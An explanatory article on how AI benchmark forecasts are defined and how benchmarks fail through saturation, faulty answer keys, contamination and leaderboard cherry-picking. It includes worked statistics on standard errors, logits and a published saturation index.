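# Choosing and switching benchmarks in forecasts of AI capability

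## What a benchmark-based forecast depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Other organisations run the same tests and keep leaderboards, which rank models by score or by users' votes. Because the scores are public and new ones appear often, forecasters now use them to state their expectations about AI. *AI and Its Consequences*, a collection of predictions on the newsletter site Substack, gives an 85% probability that a leading AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, by the end of August 2026.

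Benchmarks tend not to last. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that the best models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months of their introduction. Other benchmarks close, leak into training data or turn out to contain mistakes. A forecast can easily remain in use after its benchmark stops being useful, and anyone who wants to keep using the forecast then has to work out exactly what the forecaster was claiming.

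### The parts of the claim

One bet on Manifold, a site where users trade play money on predictions, is whether any AI model will score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2027. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

Seven things define this bet, and changing any of them makes it a different bet, even if the headline stays the same. The construct is the ability that the benchmark's makers want to measure, here something like advanced mathematical reasoning. The task set is the list of problems. The harness is the prompts, tools, budget and software used to run the model. The scoring rule turns answers into a number, here average accuracy. The resolution source is the page or body whose figure decides the outcome, and Manifold accepts any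 credible report, including blog posts. The threshold is strictly above 85.0%, and the date is midnight Pacific Time on 1 January 2027.

A benchmark's task set can change after a forecast is made. The creator of a related Manifold bet on a score of 80% counts only the original FrontierMath, whatever problems or tiers Epoch adds later. By contrast, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which concerns the hardest part of the benchmark, uses the updated version if Epoch releases one of comparable difficulty. Epoch released an updated version in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. It also corrected 123 problems in the easier tiers. The 80% bet's rule about added problems gives little guidance on corrected ones.

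A change of harness, the software around the model, can affect a score more than a new generation of models does. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath; Epoch tested o3 the following April and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that both the model and the test may have changed in between, since OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible causes: a stronger harness, more computing power per problem, or a different subset of problems (180 in OpenAI's case, 290 in Epoch's). Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. A bet on "20% by spring" would have resolved Yes on OpenAI's figure and No on Epoch's.

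The scoring rule matters about as much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs of various models and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it, which gave 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in that pool, later scored 38% on the same problems under Epoch's ordinary rule. The Tier 4 bet on Manifold excludes scores that pick the best of many graded attempts, on the grounds that mathematicians have to commit to a single answer. It also caps the AI's computing costs at the wages a human would need for the same result.

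People sometimes bet on a benchmark question before anyone has settled which source will resolve it. Near the end of 2025, a trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* was still asking whether it would be resolved using Epoch's leaderboard. The creator of another Manifold bet said they were unsure whether to use Epoch's independent test, which had weaker software, or the highest score anyone had reported. One remedy is to name a person to decide. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, makes the final decision on the Tier 4 question, which comes from an annual survey by AI Digest. In the 2025 round, he stayed anonymous on the survey's leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

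A forecast depends on how its threshold and date are defined. Epoch AI bases its scores on the revised Tier 4's 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points and "at least 90%" means solving at least 37. Dates can refer to different events. The 85% bet depends on scores reported by the deadline, whereas Lifland may count a model that came out in 2026 and was scored afterwards. Reported scores can also change. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch first gave 66.3% as the year-end result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and later raised it to 72.6%.

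The construct is the part most people care about and the only one that no resolution source reports. The same survey included RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 represents the level of human experts. The median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the actual score of 1.13, which was based on five of the seven tasks. But Epoch warns that the tasks are much cleaner than real research, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, and that a high score does not imply that AI can automate AI research.

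### One published figure, or a trend

The Manifold bets each resolve on one published figure on a given day. Other forecasters extrapolate a trend from a series of scores, with or without a bet. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which they placed on a common scale of capability. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extending this trend in a straight line put them at about 4.4 units in October 2028.

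A forecasting question can become impossible to resolve if the source it relies on is discontinued. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecaster gave 40%. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April, so the question could not be resolved. A trend based on 38 benchmarks can still be tracked if one of them is lost.

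A change of scale distorts the trend more. The units in Ho and colleagues' statistical model have no natural size, because multiplying every capability and benchmark difficulty by the same constant, and dividing the slopes by it, leaves the fit unchanged. They therefore set the scale by convention, giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Joining scores from two fits with different anchors would put a kink in the trend line that didn't reflect any change in AI capability.

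Changes in how a benchmark is run can also alter a trend. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per FrontierMath problem, because more and more models were hitting the limit. It reran only some recent strong models, so a trend line through old and new scores reflects the larger token budget as well as better models. The starting score can also be uncertain. AI Digest's survey listed the current FrontierMath score as 2%, then as 24% after o3, but Epoch later measured 10%. To predict the end-of-2025 result of 40.7%, forecasters would have needed to expect a much steeper climb from 10% than from 24%.

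### How a measure fails

There are five failures to keep apart, although one often leads to another.

- The operator stops. A notice on Ai2's *Leaderboards* page announced that the institute would archive the site at the end of April 2025 and take no new submissions.
- Scores saturate, so that the best models all sit near the ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, though o3 is the stronger model.
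- Items are contaminated, meaning that the tasks, their answers or close variants have got into the training data. OpenAI now considers SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated, by the account of a reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project.
- Items prove faulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.
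- The operator revises the measure under the same name. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) announced new scores for all 3,751 models on that leaderboard after a change of answer checker. The average on its hard mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, and the models had not changed at all.

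When an operator closes a leaderboard, the existing scores remain as valid as before. Forecasting questions that relied on the leaderboard lose their resolution source, but trends only end early. With contamination, forecasting questions still resolve on time and with a precise score, but the score no longer tracks the ability it was meant to measure, and a trend fitted to such scores rises faster than the ability does.

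Faulty problems lower the highest score a model can get, which matters most when forecasting a high threshold. One forecaster on the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* cited an error rate of "probably 10%" as a reason for doubt. If models lose the point on every faulty problem, that error rate would limit them to 90%, five points above the threshold. The guess was low, since Epoch's revision addressed errors in 42% of problems, though some of those errors may not have made a model lose the point.

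Fixing a benchmark can also void forecasts about it. Metaculus' question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered the period before September 2026. Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4, probably because Epoch replaced the problem set in June, so no forecast on that part counts. The parts on three other benchmarks received values.

### Standard errors and logits

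If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and each answer earns either 1 or 0, the standard error of its score is sqrt(p(1−p)/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite stock of similar questions, so the standard error describes how far the score may lie from the one the model would get on the whole stock. It does not describe how well those questions measure the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

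On a 500-question benchmark, the standard error is sqrt(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, for a score of 50% and sqrt(0.0291/500), or 0.76 points, for a score of 97%.

Part of that error comes from which questions were drawn, and part from the model's inconsistency, since it may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, inconsistency accounts for two thirds of the variance. If a forecast question resolves on a fixed task set, only inconsistency can change the score between runs, and on Miller's assumption this error is 1.8 points for the model at 50%. The error is at least the full 2.2 points if a forecaster treats the score as a sign of ability or switches to another benchmark.

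The formula also requires many independent questions. Grok 4 solved 1 of 48 Tier 4 problems, which Epoch reports as 2% plus or minus 2. That gives a 95% interval from −2% to 6%, even though no model can score below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), as these are, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

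The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It turns a share between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, with 50% becoming 0 and 97% becoming 3.48. The standard error of the logit is the standard error of the score times the slope of the logit at that score, 1/(p(1−p)), which gives 1/sqrt(np(1−p)).

| Score on 500 questions | Standard error | 95% interval | Logit | Standard error of the logit |
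|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 45.6% to 54.4% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 97% | 0.76 points | 95.5% to 98.5% | 3.48 | 0.26 |

On a 500-question test, a score of 97% looks almost three times as precise as a score of 50% in percentage points, but it is almost three times as noisy in logits. At 97%, only 15 wrong answers remain to distinguish the model from a better one. Correcting five of them would raise its score to 98%, a gain of 0.42 logits, whereas five more correct answers would raise a score of 50% to 51%, a gain of only 0.04 logits.

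Logits are useful for trends because scores seem to follow an S-curve. Ho and colleagues assume this shape, in which a model's score is flat while the benchmark is far too hard, climbs, and flattens again at the top. In their equation, the logit of the score equals α(C−D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope particular to the benchmark. Steady progress in capability therefore produces a straight line in logits but a curve in percentages, so a forecaster who extends the steep middle of the percentage curve will overshoot.

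This works only if the S-curve runs from 0 to 100%. Guessing alone earns 25% on a test with four options per question. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, which is a logit of 2.2, and further progress can't raise the score.

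## When top scores can no longer be told apart

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It calls a benchmark stagnated if the top models bunch together well below that maximum.

The difference matters to forecasters because a stagnated benchmark can become able to separate models again. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on the paper give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few samples. Models' scores clustered for a long time without reaching a ceiling, then spread out again after developers changed how they built models. A forecaster who took the clustering to mean that the benchmark was no longer useful would have stopped tracking it too early.

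Saturation also differs from reaching human level. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition, partly because researchers often lack good ones and because models that have passed the human score may still differ. On a benchmark with a human score of 70% and a ceiling of 98%, scores can still rise by 27 points after the first model reaches 71%.

Saturation harms some forecasts more than others. When top scores are very close, luck largely determines which company's model leads a leaderboard. Suppose one model would answer 95.5% of questions like those on the benchmark correctly and its rival 95.0%. On a fresh test of 500 such questions, the better model would come out ahead less than two times in three. Closely bunched scores have little effect on forecasts of whether any model will pass a threshold, but those forecasts depend heavily on headroom, the distance between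 the best current score and the highest score a model can get in practice.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard. The index uses the number of questions, n, and the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, s1 and s5, written as fractions.

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective" size, m = n^0.5. A test of 500 questions counts as about 22.
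2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the two models: SE = sqrt(s1(1−s1)/m + s5(1−s5)/m).
3. Divide the gap by that error: R = (s1−s5)/SE.
4. The index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the error.

An index of at least 0.9 counts as very high saturation, at least 0.7 as high, at least 0.3 as moderate, at least 0.01 as low, and anything below that as very low.

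On a 500-question benchmark where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the effective size is 22.4, the standard error is 7.1 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.92, which is very high saturation. Using an exponent of 1 instead of 0.5 removes the shrinking step, so all 500 questions count. For the same models and test, the standard error then drops to 1.5 points, R rises to 1.33 and the index falls to 0.17, which is low saturation.

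Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 as a compromise. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with an exponent of 1 the largest would have such small standard errors that almost none could ever count as saturated. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same bin. They conclude that the ordering is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring bins.

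They publish enough detail on five benchmarks for readers to repeat the calculation. LiveBench is a general test whose makers regularly refresh the questions. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard academic questions. The last two columns of the table below use the ordinary standard error, with an exponent of 1.

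| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Index, exponent 0.5 | Index, exponent 1 | R, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

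The order stays the same, as Akhtar and colleagues found, but all five benchmarks change bins, and three skip at least one.

An exponent of 1 does not give the right answer. Five models of exactly equal ability will still get slightly different scores by chance, and the gap between the best and worst of five is bigger than the gap between two models picked in advance. If their errors are independent, R will average about 1.6 with the ordinary standard error, which gives an index of about 0.07, so a perfectly saturated benchmark would usually land in the "low" bin. Shrinking the test happens to offset this, though it does so more strongly for large tests than for small ones, and there is no statistical reason why it should.

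Instead of using the bins, a forecaster can compare R, calculated with the ordinary standard error, with the values chance would produce. If five models were equally good, R would exceed 2.7 only about one time in twenty. By that standard, the top models on LiveBench and MATH-500 are indistinguishable, as are those in the 95% and 93% example. The top models on TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam clearly differ. LiveCodeBench narrowly separates the first model from the fifth, although the published index rates it as highly saturated. This test is still somewhat cautious, because models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the standard error of the gap smaller than the formula implies.

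The index has another limitation, which changing the exponent would not fix. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best observed score instead. The best model is then at the ceiling by definition, and the index measures only how close the top five scores are to each other. LiveBench gets 0.99 even though its leading models score about 79%, which the paper attributes to stagnation. A forecaster who sees a high index should therefore check the scores themselves. The limitation matters beyond this paper because *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already extended the index to seven writing benchmarks.

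### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that had a clear scoring procedure, a reasonably current leaderboard and, generally, mentions in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old, and 23 researchers recorded their properties.

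Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The paper's headline claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is based on the 29. That count includes stagnated benchmarks, and it would be lower with an exponent of 1, since a larger effective size can only reduce the index. "Nearly half" is best read as a rough description of how often leading models score close together.

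Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9% among those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties, and the paper's conclusions rely on that result. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but with only 60 benchmarks and many properties, it may have partly fitted noise. A forecaster can reasonably expect a benchmark to become less useful as it ages, but this study is weak evidence of how fast.

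Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the same two-point gap produces a lower index on a larger test. Using larger tests is still good practical advice, since more questions make it easier to tell similar models apart.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design may help. Their examples of expert-written benchmarks that had lasted included BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC-AGI. But by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, matching the previous top scores on both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

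Several other properties made no clear difference to saturation. Open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but that difference disappeared when the researchers took age into account.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions the operator keeps secret, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. This is the finding most likely to mislead a forecaster. Akhtar and Reuel's slides go further and list the protective effect of private test sets among the myths the study busted.

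However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard of significance. Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The researchers compared index values, which uses more information than counting saturated benchmarks, but with four private benchmarks this comparison could still detect only a very large difference. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether secrecy delays saturation. Secrecy has a separate benefit in keeping questions out of training data, and this result is not a reason for forecasters to mark down a private benchmark.

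### Ceilings

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) notes that mislabelled answers can make a score of 100% unattainable. Labelling errors matter more as scores rise. When a model is marked wrong on half the questions, it did answer most of those incorrectly. But *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a harder set of Korean questions, observes that once models pass about 80%, the remaining errors often come from ambiguous wording or inconsistent labels.

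If 8% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 92%. A forecasting question about whether any model will reach 95% should then resolve No, however capable models become, unless a model reproduces some of the wrong answers. That would suggest the key had leaked into its training data. A forecaster who puts 90% on Yes because progress has been fast can therefore be wrong even if models keep improving quickly.

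A ceiling also makes steady progress look like a slowdown. If the best model solves 50% of the correctly marked questions in the first year, and its logit on those questions rises by 1 every year, it solves 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% of them over five years. If 8% of the answer key is wrong, the published scores are 46%, 67%, 81%, 88% and 90%.

The yearly gains shrink from 21 points to 3. They still shrink when the published scores are converted to logits, from 0.88 to 0.28. Someone who doesn't know about the faulty answers will probably conclude that AI progress is slowing. To recover the steady trend, a forecaster has to divide each score by the ceiling of 0.92 before taking logits.

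It is hard to know the highest score a model could reach on a benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates this ceiling by fitting S-shaped curves to the best scores over time. The estimates are 94% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, based on seven and eight data points respectively. For MMLU, the curve fits only slightly better than a straight line, which has no ceiling, and the same method puts the ceiling of the programming test HumanEval at 104%. A forecaster can't use curves like these to determine whether a 95% threshold is reachable. It is more reliable to have specialists check the benchmark's answers to the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

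Some ceilings come from the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a model into small games without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that matches the baseline reaches the ceiling, and using fewer actions earns no extra credit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. If a later model needs half as many actions as Astra, its score will barely be higher.

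### Floors

Progress can be just as hard to see at the bottom of the scale. It is hard to tell whether a model has improved when its score is close to what guessing would earn, and on a test that is far too hard, models can improve a great deal while still failing nearly every task.

The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 pushed weak models' scores especially close to zero. For each level, the rule divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the human needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. A much better model that needs 50 gets 4%.

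When the benchmark opened, the best of the four models that The Decoder listed scored 0.37% and the worst scored zero. With those scores, and four models instead of five, the saturation index is above 0.95 for a test of any size up to the benchmark's full 135 games. That would count as "very high" saturation, even though no model had begun to solve the benchmark.

When the top score was 1.5%, logits would have given forecasters a much better idea than percentages of how quickly it could climb. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness. The steps between these five scores were about 1, 6, 22 and 33 percentage points, which looks like sharp acceleration. In logits,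 the steps were 1.3, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4, a nearly constant gain with each new leader. Logits are only a rough guide here, because the score measures efficiency rather than the share of correct answers.

Very low scores can also reflect the harness, the software that runs the model on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness, which did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

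### How long benchmarks last

Saturation was common well before today's chatbots. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with data up to mid-2022. They grouped the series of record scores by the shape of their curves, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these 1,079 series, 460 grew continuously, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

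Ott and colleagues did not separate saturation from stagnation. A record can level off because models have reached the ceiling, because the technology has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. A flat record may not stay flat, since more than a fifth of the series had a flat stretch that ended in a burst. Continuous growth can end too. Their example of continuous growth was the image-recognition test ImageNet, on which Akhtar and colleagues now describe most new models as near the ceiling.

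More recent benchmarks have often stayed useful for less than two years. *KAIO* found that leading models passed 80% on earlier Korean benchmarks within about 25 weeks of release. The table below covers four benchmarks designed to be hard for the best models of their day.

| Benchmark | Released | High score and date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Top five models still 11.4 points apart in Akhtar and colleagues' 2026 study | Not saturated at that point |
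| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 90.4%, July 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The Tier 4 figure that Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives for GPT-6 Astra follows Epoch's corrections to the problem set and matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. One high score doesn't make a benchmark saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense, because weaker models may still be spread out below it. But for a forecast of the best score, the only possible improvement left is one more correct answer.

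Whether ARC-AGI-3 has saturated depends on the harness. Astra has 37 points of headroom on ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It has almost none on the other harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. After GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, Alberto remarked that extending the line on the chart would have the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. That happened in September, but only on the second harness. A forecasting question about "saturation by December" that didn't name a harness would have left forecasters arguing over which result counted.

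Even the score of 99.9% leaves open what the benchmark measures. ARC Prize's organisers told Live Science (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*) that saturating the benchmark does not prove general intelligence, because its closed and predictable games lack the complexity of the real world.

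## When scores rise because the test has leaked or been gamed

Contamination lets a model earn points by remembering test material from its training data, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark, adds that researchers can sometimes detect a leak afterwards but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages.

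Scores can also rise without a leak into the training data, because developers train models on the kind of task a benchmark contains, because a model looks up answers during the test, or because a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Each of these affects a forecast differently.

### Practice and lookups

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024). They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher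 on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The differences disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks.

Two further experiments suggest that practice, not leaked answers, caused the gap. Giving extra practice to only some of the older models produced a gap of similar size. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. AI could still have been improving, since the comparison holds computing power fixed and developers kept using more of it.

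In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found something similar for mathematical reasoning. Versions of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained further seemed to beat the original by 27 points on average. They gave all the models a short round of practice on the benchmark's own questions, using one worked answer and then rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap nearly vanished, although one version that had learned from a stronger model kept its lead. They also found that, with the earlier method of adjusting for practice, the choice of practice material could change a model's score on MATH-500 by more than 16 points.

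The gains from practice are real but narrow. They should carry over to another benchmark with the same kind of task, while remembered answers don't help with new questions.

Models with web access can also find answers while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages with context that narrows down the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Lookups can inflate a model's score even if its training data was clean, but they are easier to catch than contaminated training data because evaluators can read a record of what the model searched for. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checked every model's actions for lookups.

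### Publishing the best of many variants

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into ratings. The method assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate of one model's skill, which is not true if a developer privately enters several variants and publishes only the one that did best.

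*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 and academic labs had none. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To see how much luck matters, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its figures conflict. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

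Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

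In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued that Arena's first replies skipped over the cherry-picking. He asked for a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tried.

Most of the dispute about the size of the gain is over how much the variants' ratings differ. On average, the best of 20 random draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65. The ratings of identical copies vary much less. Their margins of error, around 21 points either way, imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck.

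Arena is right that this luck fades with new votes. Any remaining gain reflects real differences between variants, at least in how much voters like them, and it lasts if the developer releases the variant it tested. Willison recounts that Meta did not release the Llama 4 variant it had tested. A forecast of which company will lead the Arena on a given day is therefore least reliable when the leaders are within about 20 points of each other and one of them is new.

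Developers can also train models to suit the Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-like prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result still shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how much the model's score on the Arena would rise.

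### Detecting a leak

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model reproducing test material that was not in its prompt. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to check for this in SWE-bench Verified. At first, the model sees only a task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, with none of the code. The researchers then grade how much it recalls: nothing useful, the affected files, the logic of the repair, or the solution's actual code.

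Naming the right file is weak evidence that a model has seen the test, because models may know how a popular software project is organised. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recalled the file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test on four base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a benchmark question, and counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

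The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last of the four models. This overcorrects, because a model may be able to solve a question it also remembers. On GSM8K, ERNIE fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still count as correct, and it had answered about 86% of those correctly. If those questions are typical, the leak added about 5 points to its score, rather than the 74 points that the recalculation removed. The leak may have added more if ERNIE had also seen some of those questions without reciting them.

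The paper also looked for leaks in coding agents. In one task from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, the agent has to harmonise a melody. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading tests check for, though the instructions don't mention them. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An AI judge identified these cases. An agent could guess some rules, such as conventional vocal ranges, but guessing is a harder way to explain the rise from one version to the next.

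Recall tests can miss a leak that helps a model even though the model can't recite the answer. Some other methods look for text that a model assigns unusually high probability, but those probabilities aren't available for most commercial models. *SWE Atlas* found that agents' successful solutions were mostly unlike the reference solutions, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination.

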